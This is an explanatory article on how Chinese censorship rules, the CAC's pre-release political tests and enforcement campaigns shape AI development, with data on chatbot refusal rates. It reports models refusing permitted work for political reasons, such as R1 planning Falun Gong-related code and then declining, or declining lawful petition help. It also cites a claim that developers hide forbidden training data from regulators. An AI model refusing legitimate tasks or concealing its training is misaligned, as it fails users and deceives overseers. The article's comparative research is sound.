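# Whether censorship and limits on dissent constrain AI development and safety in China

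## How the party-state controls information and oversees AI developers

China produces the strongest AI models outside the United States. It is also a one-party state in which the Chinese Communist Party controls the press, polices the internet and suppresses organised opposition. Since 2023, national rules have extended the party's limits on political content to chatbots. Some observers expect censorship and fear of punishment to slow AI research or keep dangers hidden. Others think an authoritarian government can direct money and talent to AI faster than a democracy can, or that politics matters little compared with the shortage of advanced chips.

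Information control is everything a state does to shape what people can know and say: censorship, propaganda, surveillance and pressure to self-censor. Dissent is open disagreement with official policy or with an employer, from a critical post to an organised protest.

### Who builds the models

Most of the growth in Chinese AI comes from private technology firms, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a survey of the country's industrial policy for AI. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, is the start-up best known abroad. Its R1 model of early 2025 persuaded many people, including Chinese leaders, that the country had reached the frontier of AI. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It's also keeping it in line* reported that the third generation of Kimi came close to the best American systems on independent tests in 2026. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and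 MiniMax are less prominent. The big internet companies build models too: Alibaba has Qwen, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) has Doubao, Tencent has Hunyuan and Baidu has Ernie.

The state backs its own laboratories, such as the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and universities such as Tsinghua supply research and staff. The state also supports private firms through vouchers for subsidised computing time and an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups.

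All of these organisations make language models in roughly the same way. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through a neural network, which repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the network's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine its output. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer uses sample answers, human ratings and automatic checks to train it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Finally, the company can add filters to the software that runs its website or app, to block a question before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user.

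Political restrictions can be added at any of these points. Where they are added matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, note that a filter in the company's own service applies only to that service, whereas a restriction trained into the weights is included in every copy of the model.

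### Who oversees them

The regulator that AI companies deal with most is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which supervises online content and public AI services. The CAC is both a state agency and a party body, because it also serves as the office of the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Party staff also help draft laws. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, a page on NPC Observer, a site that tracks the Chinese legislature, lists that party office as one of the law's two principal drafters. The party's Central Propaganda Department sends instructions to the media.

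Other ministries focus more on growth. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) handles economic planning, the Ministry of Science and Technology funds and coordinates research, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees telecoms, electronics and software. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) controls exports. In October 2026, it and the science ministry proposed adding some AI technology to the list of restricted exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examined the proposal's possible effect on open-weight releases.

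Power has shifted among these bodies several times. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, traces the changes from 2017, when the science ministry led a national AI plan and the CAC played only a marginal role. The CAC became dominant between 2020 and 2022, during a wider crackdown on technology companies. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Chinese economy slowed, and the government softened its draft rules for chatbots after companies and scholars objected. The NDRC signed the final version, the Interim Measures of 2023, directly after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. In China, the order of signatures roughly reflects influence.

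Carnegie argues that leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind or when the economy is weak. Since DeepSeek's success, technological confidence has favored tighter control while the weak economy has favored looser control. Policy has changed direction only a few times in eight years, so the pattern is of limited use for predicting what comes next, but it is evidence against treating the party-state as a single actor with a fixed preference for control.

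### Delegated enforcement

Officials make companies censor on the state's behalf and punish them when they fail, rather than reading most of the forbidden material themselves. This delegated enforcement is much older than chatbots, and the best inside record of how it works comes from social media companies.

Censorship on Chinese platforms begins with vague orders that companies have to interpret. *A Day in the Life of an Internet Censor*, by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu (2026), follows a man who took a job in 2011 deleting posts for Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou that July, killing 40 people, the propaganda department told the media: "Do not question. Do not elaborate. Do not associate." There was no official list of banned words, so each company compiled its own and updated it as directives arrived. These came from many offices.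 A former Weibo employee in China Digital Times' *Documents Show How Weibo Filters Sensitive News* ranked the CAC highest but said even the agriculture ministry could order the company to remove posts.

Companies are liable for prohibited content they miss. During riots in Xinjiang in 2009, the authorities shut down several of Weibo's rivals for censoring too slowly, and Weibo, which carried only official news of the riots, took over the market. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised the maximum fine for failing to stop, remove, record or report prohibited content from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the gravest cases, according to Mondaq's *Key amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law*. Regulators can reduce or waive penalties for a company that corrects the fault promptly and can document that it was not to blame, so companies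 have a reason to keep records of their diligence. For Alibaba or ByteDance, the suspension of a product would matter much more than a fine of that size. The same amendments commit the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, according to the US Library of Congress's *China* (2026).

A company that may lose its business for leaving up a forbidden post removes too much. Deleting a harmless post only annoys one user, so deleting is the safer choice when the line is unclear. Legal scholars call this collateral censorship. Users also censor themselves. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), Nathan Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, describes people who stay silent or use coded language because they know the risks. On the platforms he describes, AI filters now screen posts first and human reviewers decide the doubtful cases.

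Specialised CAC teams have also audited chatbots for compliance, Carnegie reports, concentrating on how often a model responds acceptably to politically sensitive questions. The CAC also runs campaigns against particular abuses. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, says that authorities removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts in one such campaign. The CAC said that Doubao, Qwen, Ernie Bot and Tencent's Yuanbao had tightened their review of training material and output. The campaign's stated targets were AI-made falsehoods, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors, so the totals do not measure political censorship, although "false information" is a broad category that could include political content.

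Companies do not always comply with censorship directives. Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, analysed leaked documents from Weibo's owner and found that it disobeyed 16% of government directives, chiefly because it feared being stricter than its competitor Tencent. Competition for users can therefore weaken the tendency to remove too much content. AI companies also compete for users, who can easily leave a chatbot that refuses too many ordinary questions.

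### What the censors remove

The best-known research on Chinese censorship, King, Pan and Roberts's *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), found that censors mainly targeted collective organising and gave criticism of the government much lower priority. The researchers collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could remove them, and later found that about 13% had disappeared. They had sorted their 85 topics by political sensitivity in advance, but sensitivity predicted surprisingly little about which posts would be removed. Censors removed 24% of posts on the most sensitive topics and 16% on the least.

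Censorship varied widely with the kind of event people were posting about. The team found 87 sudden bursts of posting, identified the event behind each, and compared the percentage of posts censored during the burst with the percentage censored on the same topic at other times. Censorship during bursts averaged 27 percentage points higher for events with the potential to bring people together, such as protests, but 1 point lower for government policies and 4 points lower for other news. Censors also deleted a large share of posts that contained pornography or criticized the censors.

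A post's stance for or against the government had little effect on whether censors removed it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang province. Censors removed posts about the rumour in bulk, although it had nothing to do with the state. They also deleted local posts supporting an environmental campaigner whom the central government favoured but who had a record of organising people.

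That study could not detect posts that automatic filters stopped before publication. For a follow-up, *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted posts of randomly assigned types. Two-thirds of the sites held some posts for automatic review, mostly by crude keyword matching. As in the earlier study, the sites ultimately allowed criticism of top leaders but blocked posts about collective action. The team also set up its own website and asked the software supplier's support staff how to keep it within the rules. The staff advised hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users.

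Later work has narrowed the finding. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, pointed out that many posts in the 2013 sample coincided with official campaigns asking the public to criticise draft policies, so the state had requested some of the criticism it tolerated. Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, studied the users whom platforms reported to the government and found that a writer's identity often mattered more than the content, and that influential people outside the party drew the most attention. Both original studies also predate most of Xi Jinping's time in power, during which controls have tightened. The evidence still supports the weaker claim that censors care more about coordination and rival influence than about complaint itself.

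Rulers have a reason to tolerate some complaints, because local officials hide their failures from their superiors and the centre can learn from angry posts which corrupt or incompetent officials to replace. After the Wenzhou train crash, millions of people used Weibo to ask why the second train had not stopped and why workers were burying wreckage. Censors had orders to delete such posts but could not keep up. The government eventually admitted serious design flaws and neglect of safety management, and punished officials. The case shows how much public complaint can bring to light, but it is poor evidence of deliberate tolerance.

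An AI developer has less reason than the state's censors to be selective about what it blocks. National leaders may benefit from reading a complaint about a mayor, but the company whose chatbot helped to write it takes on risk without that benefit. Liu and colleagues therefore expect developers to block more than the state's own censors do, refusing some plain criticism as well as requests to organise. They add that such restrictions affect ordinary tasks like drafting and translating, and that outsiders can't count refusals as they can deleted posts, because only the user sees a refusal. Carnegie argues, however, that a chatbot's stray remark about Tiananmen threatens the party much less than a post that millions share, because a chatbot answers one person at a time. Officials may have relaxed a little once they realised this.

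### Three questions and the missing comparison

Arguments about whether censorship "holds back" Chinese AI often conflate pace, transparency and safety culture, which can vary independently. Pace is how quickly developers produce more capable models. Transparency is how much they tell outsiders about how they built a model, which tests they ran and what went wrong. Safety culture is whether people inside an organisation look for problems, report them and act on them.

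A company can improve its models every few months and publish the weights while disclosing nothing about its safety tests. Another might have engineers who report every fault to their managers and the regulator, while the public is told nothing. Political control could also harm technical progress, fault reporting or public disclosure without harming the other two. For example, an engineer who is afraid to contradict a superior may not report a fault, even in a laboratory that is otherwise progressing very quickly.

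These effects are hard to measure because there is no uncensored China to compare with. The United States, the most obvious comparison, differs in many other ways, including access to chips, private investment, talent and training data. American export controls have cut Chinese developers off from the most advanced chips, and RAND describes companies rationing their computing power as a result. Private investment from Chinese technology companies is in the tens of billions of dollars, compared with the $100 billion to $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project alone.

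These factors are themselves partly tied to politics. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the year to early 2025, which Carnegie attributes to slow growth, geopolitical uncertainty and regulatory scrutiny. Censorship has also helped Chinese firms by keeping most large Western competitors out of their home market, and without it China would probably have different AI companies.

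Comparing one country before and after a rule change has a similar problem. The 2023 softening of the rules came within a year of both ChatGPT's release and the first American controls on advanced AI chips, and any of the three could explain what Chinese developers did next. Liu and colleagues avoid comparing countries by giving one model the same request several times, changing only the setting from China to a foreign or fictional place. Any difference in refusals must then come from the political content, but their method cannot show whether the law, the training data or the company's own caution caused it.

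Self-censorship is even harder to study. King and colleagues could count the posts that censors deleted, but not the posts that people were afraid to write. Research projects that nobody proposed leave just as little evidence.

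## The political tests a chatbot must pass before release, and their cost

Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must satisfy the CAC that the model will stay within political limits. This requirement comes from the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or counts as "fake and harmful information". It also covers terrorism, obscenity, discrimination, copyright and privacy, which democracies regulate too. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, much as a newspaper is responsible for its articles.

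Article 17 requires any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator before release. The phrase comes from older rules on recommendation algorithms. According to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor Bit Wise, it generally covers any public chatbot or image generator.

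The draft that the CAC published in April 2023 was harsher than the final rules. It required training data and output to be "true and accurate", which Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), called a potentially insurmountable hurdle. A language model learns to produce likely text from web pages that contain many errors and contradictions, so no developer can guarantee that all its output is true. Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime were among those who objected, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. The final rules kept the political prohibitions, but Article 7 now requires only "effective measures" to increase the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data. The law firm Han Kun (2023) judged the final rules more tolerant of immature services.

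### From values to test questions

Article 4 contains no requirements that an engineer can measure. TC260, the state committee that writes cybersecurity standards, supplied the detail in February 2024 in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), better known as GB/T 45654-2025, turned most of that document into a national standard that took effect in November 2025. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft the national standard, so large developers can probably meet its thresholds. The standard is recommended, so a company breaks no law by departing from it, but the documents a company must file follow its outline.

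The Chinese word *anquan* in both titles means both safety and security, but here it mostly means control of content. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, obscenity, false information | 50 |
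| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | copyright, trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | defamation, privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

Checks begin before training. The developer must sample each proposed source of training data, which can be a whole website or an open dataset, and exclude the source if more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy", which covers the first four groups of risks. After collection it samples again and applies the same limit. If a developer samples 1,000 pages from a foreign news site and finds forbidden material on 60, it must exclude the entire site, including the pages with no forbidden material. The developer must then filter everything it has kept. In a final check, reviewers read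 at least 4,000 items and an automatic tool scans at least a tenth of the data. At least 96% of items must be clean in the manual check and 98% in the automatic one.

To test the finished model, the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it every month. It asks the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

A model can reach the 90% pass rate even if it answers half the questions on core values unacceptably. If a company writes only the minimum of 400 such questions for a 2,000-question bank, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 200 of them. The model could fail about 100 of those and still pass if it made no other mistakes. The test is stricter in another way, because it applies to what the model itself produces, before any other processing. A filter on the company's website therefore can't make a failing model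 pass. At least on paper, this pushes developers to train political limits into the weights.

The committee left some of the 2024 clauses out of the national standard. One had barred developers from training on any information that the state blocks. Another had required companies that build on someone else's model to choose one already filed with the regulator. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama, but some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still get one approved if it fine-tuned the model enough to comply. The committee also dropped a brief instruction to watch for long-term dangers, such as AI that replicates itself.

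### Refusing enough, but not too much

A model could avoid every forbidden statement by refusing to answer anything, so the standard also tests refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, covering core values and discrimination, and at least 500 that it must answer. The must-answer questions have to cover delicate subjects, including China's political system, beliefs, national image, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, as well as subjects such as gender and health. The company then draws at least 300 questions at random from each set. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the must-refuse questions and no more than 5% of the must-answer questions.

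In samples of 300 questions, the 5% limits allow the model to answer 15 forbidden questions and refuse 15 legitimate ones. Suppose an engineer starts with a filter that blocks any question mentioning a national leader, Tibet, Taiwan or 1989. It might stop 297 of the 300 forbidden questions, or 99%. But it would also block questions about how China chooses its president or which mountain in Tibet is the highest. If it blocked 60 of the 300 legitimate questions, its refusal rate for those questions would be 20%, four times the limit.

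The engineer might then try a permissive filter that blocks only open calls to overthrow the government or break up the country. It might refuse just 3 must-answer questions, or 1%. But it would miss requests made indirectly, for example as a satirical poem or a scene in a novel, and might catch only 210 of the 300 forbidden requests, or 70%.

Making either filter stricter or looser reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To pass both tests, the engineer needs a system that better distinguishes the two kinds of question. Suppose a classifier gives every question a risk score, and the scores for forbidden and legitimate questions follow bell curves of equal width. A single cut-off can satisfy both limits only if the averages of the two curves are at least 3.3 standard deviations apart. A classifier that good would score a random forbidden question higher than a random legitimate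 one about 99 times out of 100. A list of banned words, which ignores context, is unlikely to be that accurate on realistic questions.

The company writes its own test questions, so it could make the test easier by choosing obviously forbidden questions for the model to refuse and uncontroversial ones for it to answer. Bit Wise writes in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the 2024 draft of the national standard, that the tests involve no deliberate attempts to trick the model. The 2025 text also puts the two refusal thresholds in an appendix marked "for reference", while the 90% pass rate is in the main body.

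Provincial regulators often want more than the standard requires, according to advice from the technology company NetEase, reported by Bit Wise. NetEase recommends 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and a refusal rate of at least 97% on the must-refuse set. It sells compliance services, so it has a reason to recommend extra work, but aiming above the 95% minimum also makes statistical sense. A model with a true refusal rate of exactly 95% would fail a test of 300 randomly sampled questions about 40% of the time, compared with about 2% for a model at 97%.

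### How a filing proceeds

Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 who had guided companies through the process. A company usually starts with a simple algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. For a public chatbot, it then submits its self-assessment, service agreement, data labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It also sets up accounts so that provincial officials can test the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company fine-tunes the model and the officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds. A company cannot formally fail, but some may repeat this process for a long time. The CAC does not publish its test questions, but the lawyers all expected political content to be the main concern.

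Scholars disagree about whether this process works like a licence. Sheehan thinks it does, because regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied. Angela Zhang, another scholar of Chinese AI policy, describes many firms as merely registering their assessments with local offices. Officials can hold up the launch of a newly developed model, which supports Sheehan's view. Zhang's account fits apps that call an already registered model, since they need only a local registration.

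The number of approved services has risen quickly. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) counts for 2023 and 2024. *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) gives the counts for the end of 2025, and *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (ABC Color, 2026) gives those for August 2026. The latest figures come from the CAC's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

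| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | – |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Approvals averaged about 20 a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. CAC head Zhuang Rongwen promised in August 2024 to streamline filing and reduce companies' compliance costs. The rise is consistent with that promise, but growth in the number of applicants could also explain it. ABC Color warns that the totals are not counts of models or companies.

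The CAC publishes only successful registrations, so its figures don't show how many models were rejected. In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36Kr estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had registered. The rest had not necessarily had trouble registering. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

### Inspections after launch

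Supervision continues after approval. Under Article 19, inspectors can make a provider explain where its training data came from, how it labelled the data and how its algorithms work. The provider must also give them the technical and data support they need.

In 2025 the CAC also ran a national "Clear and Bright" campaign against the misuse of AI. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes a first phase aimed at unfiled models, training data and companies' content controls, and a second aimed at uses of AI such as spreading rumours, making pornography and impersonating others. In Shanghai, by June 2025, platforms had blocked or removed more than 820,000 items and taken down over 2,700 AI agents that broke the rules. Officials there also summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with fictional characters, over vulgar content. Across the country, penalties mostly concerned content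 and missing filings. The campaign returned in 2026, and officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in its first phase, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). These totals do not count political content separately either.

The police also inspect AI services. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题* reports the police cybersecurity bureau's findings from checks of filed and registered services during 2026. More than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data. Leading model makers had left the vetting and training of outsourced labellers entirely to contractors. Over 200 services lacked proof that they met the state's cybersecurity grading rules. The police concluded that most operators focused on making models "say fewer wrong things" and neglected the security of their data and networks. The bureau has an interest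 in promoting cybersecurity, its own field, but its conclusion is unusually direct evidence that the emphasis on content draws attention away from other kinds of safety.

### What compliance costs

Meeting the written minimum costs a large company little. The manual checks cover 4,000 items of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 refusal questions, which would take one person about five weeks at two minutes each. Filtering an entire training set and repeatedly fine-tuning the model cost much more, but developers publish little about these costs.

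The best-documented effect of the tests is delay. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 registry records and estimated that review usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model, and two to three months for a service that deploys an existing one unchanged. The register shows no sign that each new version goes through another months-long review. It mostly lists families of models, with DeepSeek's V3 and R1 sharing one entry, and few developers have filed updates separately. Under the standard, companies are supposed to repeat their own assessment after an important update. The delay probably affects newcomers and a company's first product most.

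In early 2024, Yu noted in *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* that DeepSeek had disclosed setting up a twenty-person group to write safety test cases. The group covered many kinds of safety, so only part of its work was political, and it is unclear how long the task lasted. In April 2024, Alibaba publicly urged regulators to avoid excessive control of training data and to rely more on restricting output.

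Apple's delayed launch of its AI features in China is a recent example, but it is hard to interpret. Chinese regulators approved the features, called Apple Intelligence, for iPhones in July 2026, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026), and Shanghai's regulator announced the registration for tablets and laptops in November. Alibaba, whose Qwen model powers some of the features, said they would reach users in December, so about five months of the wait for iPhone owners came after approval. Apple also trained a separate model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's help, which was an added expense, but it may have had reasons other than censorship.

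The press has reported much larger numbers. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* summarised *Wall Street Journal* reporting from July 2024 that the CAC required 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test for safe answers, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. The first range is 10 to 35 times the standard's minimum. It comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, and regulators were still improvising at the time, so it may be accurate for some companies and wrong for most. Axios also argued that the work takes staff and computing power that could have improved the models. That is surely true to some degree, but the article gave no measurement.

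There is even less evidence about companies that stayed away from chatbots. Mint cites Sheehan as saying that the testing requirements delayed some early launches and pushed some companies out of generative AI, but it gives no names or numbers. The claim is plausible because politically sensitive output can hurt a company commercially. In October 2023, shares in the AI company iFlytek tumbled after social media users accused one of its devices of generating an essay critical of Mao Zedong. Mint adds that compliance costs can favour rich incumbents such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, so the rules may reduce competition even where they do little to slow the leading developers.

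Some companies may also avoid the costs by cheating. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that developers can train on forbidden data and hide it from regulators. The police findings of 2026 make this claim more plausible.

### Who escapes the tests

Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train and study a model without filing it, and a bank can use one internally. Services that Chinese companies offer only abroad are also exempt. The rules do cover foreign services that reach people in China, and Article 20 allows the authorities to block those that break them.

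Some people therefore think the problem is exaggerated. Marianne Lu, then a Stanford undergraduate, argued in the South China Morning Post in January 2024 that censorship constrains only public chatbots, while most of the economic and military gains from AI will come from elsewhere. One of her examples was a Huawei model for coal mines, which monitors camera feeds of the ropes on mine cars and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It does not generate political text. Employees at Chinese technology companies told Lu that they did not find the rules particularly onerous, though these were informal conversations.

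The argument is convincing for specialised industrial systems and weaker for general-purpose models. A company like DeepSeek or Moonshot typically uses the same model family for its public chatbot and for the coding and office tools it sells to businesses. If it plans to offer the model to the public, it has to apply the limits on data sources before pretraining, long before any filing. Whatever it trains into the weights to pass the output test will also be in the business products. The exemption may also be narrower in practice, since industry insiders told Bit Wise that regulators sometimes include products meant only for business customers. Public chatbots are also no longer a minor use of the technology, since more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by the middle of 2026.

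### Regulated and still competitive

Sheehan accepts that the tests had costs but doubts they did lasting damage. In June 2026 he argued that well-designed regulation can reduce harm and still leave companies free to compete, and told American readers to "just look at China". Mint supports the point with Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which counted 35 notable models from Chinese institutions in 2025 and 59 from American ones, and described the performance gap as "effectively closed".

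This refutes the prediction, common in 2023, that political tests would keep China from building good chatbots. But China could still be moving more slowly than it would without the tests, even if it stays competitive. In July 2026, the American think tank CSIS put Chinese models "only months" behind the American frontier, a gap similar in length to the two to five months a review takes. However, a slow review mainly delays a product's release in China. A developer can train its next model while officials examine the current one, and Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch abroad while they wait. The limits on training data and the fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse are the requirements that could affect how capable it is.

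## How political refusals affect a model's answers and other abilities

To pass the CAC's tests, Chinese developers train their models to refuse requests on politically sensitive subjects. These political refusals make a chatbot less useful to anyone asking about Chinese politics. They would handicap Chinese AI much more if they also made models worse at programming, reading company reports or recalling facts.

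### Where a refusal sits

A refusal can come from the model's weights or from software around the model. Besides using the training methods and filters described earlier, a developer can add restrictive instructions to every prompt (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*).

Training a model on sample refusals adjusts its weights until a refusal becomes the most likely reply to a question about, for example, the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The model doesn't store a list of banned subjects. The same weights produce all of its answers, so it can also refuse harmless questions that resemble the samples. Pan and Xu (2026) describe a possible example in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. DeepSeek refused to give them travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, perhaps because nearby rock inscriptions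 praise Mao Zedong. A keyword filter could also have caused the refusal.

DeepSeek describes its filter in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced its R1 model. After each exchange, software compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with eleven safety standards, and uses V3's assessment to decide whether to retract the exchange. Most standards cover topics such as violence, fraud and privacy, but one requires answers to comply with local policies and laws, which in China include the political limits of the Interim Measures.

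DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the filter on 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, harm and ethics. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions and rejected 5.6%. With it, unsafe answers fell to 8.5% and rejections rose to 27.3%. The test had no category for politics, so it shows only that such a filter can block safe answers along with unsafe ones. OpenAI's o1 rejected 50.4% of the same questions, so high rejection rates are not unique to Chinese companies' models.

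A provider's service can also delete whole conversations. In manual tests of Baidu's Ernie Bot, Pan and Xu saw the service suggest a change of subject and then erase the conversation from the user's history.

The same model can therefore behave differently depending on how a user reaches it. Spörer (2026) asked Kimi K2.6 questions about company reports in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* Moonshot's API rejected 20 of them as "high risk", but the model answered all 20 when Spörer sent identical requests to Moonshot through an outside reseller.

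A company that downloads an open-weight model avoids these outer layers but still gets any refusals trained into the weights. The American security company CrowdStrike ran the full R1 model without DeepSeek's filters and reported the results in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 planned the program in detail in its written reasoning, then refused with a one-line apology. Since no outside filter was present, the refusal must have come from the weights.

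Refusals can pass into models with a different name and maker. Developers often "distil" a large model by training a smaller one on its answers. CrowdStrike tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, and it showed largely the same biases as R1, often more strongly. *R1dacted* (Naseh et al., 2025) studied questions that Chinese models refuse and other models answer. According to a summary in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), it found that R1's refusals persisted across languages and carried over to its distilled versions. A foreign company could therefore build a product on an American base model and still inherit some Chinese political limits.

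### How often models refuse political questions

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones (Pan also co-wrote the 2013 study of deleted social media posts). They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, in random order, but could not complete all 100 for Ernie Bot. Software counted a reply as a refusal if it was under 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

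| Model | Year | Share of questions refused in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% |

The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals.

This gap could arise even if developers did not deliberately censor their models. Chinese developers train on more Chinese text, much of which censors have already removed, and they may have less computing power or serve customers with different tastes. To check the effect of the training text, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, which is consistent with censored training text causing some of the refusals. But the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between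 Chinese and American models.

The paper also looks separately at 30 of the 145 questions that were less sensitive, on subjects such as regulations and historical events that Chinese media discuss openly. Most of the gap between the Chinese models and the others disappeared on these questions. If weaker technology or different customers explained the refusals, the Chinese models should have done about as badly here too.

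Pan and Xu warn that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before the Interim Measures took effect, which fits the idea that the rules increased refusals. But it also came from an academic setting, which could equally explain its low refusal rate. Four Chinese models are too few to separate the two explanations. Three of the four date from 2023 and the fourth from early 2025, so the percentages describe products that their makers have since replaced.

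The rates are also high because the researchers chose subjects that the state censors. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek and two OpenAI models to repeat Wikipedia text about 421 social issues, of which only 20 were chosen because they are sensitive in China. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, although DeepSeek often refused requests about those 20 issues.

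### The same request in different countries

Liu and colleagues ran a newer test on four Chinese models (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max) and four American ones. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government to set each one in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place.

| Developers | Set in China | Set abroad | Set in a fictional place |
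|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% refused | 24.0% refused | 28.5% refused |
| Four American models | 22.9% refused | 0.0% refused | 0.3% refused |

Kimi, for instance, gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. The American models also refused more often when the setting was China, though their developers have no obligations to the CAC. Perhaps they treat political activity there as dangerous for the user. This may also explain part of the difference in the Chinese models' refusals between settings, but that difference is nearly three times as large as the American models'.

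Some requests asked for help expressing an opinion, such as a statement about a policy, while others asked for help mobilising people around it. The Chinese models refused 32.6% of the opinion requests and 59.7% of the mobilising requests. Whether the cause was pro- or anti-government mattered less. Refusals rose from 23.6% for opinions to 53.7% for mobilising when the cause was pro-government, and from 41.7% to 65.7% when it was anti-government. This pattern resembles what King and colleagues found on social media. The American models showed the same tendency about half as strongly.

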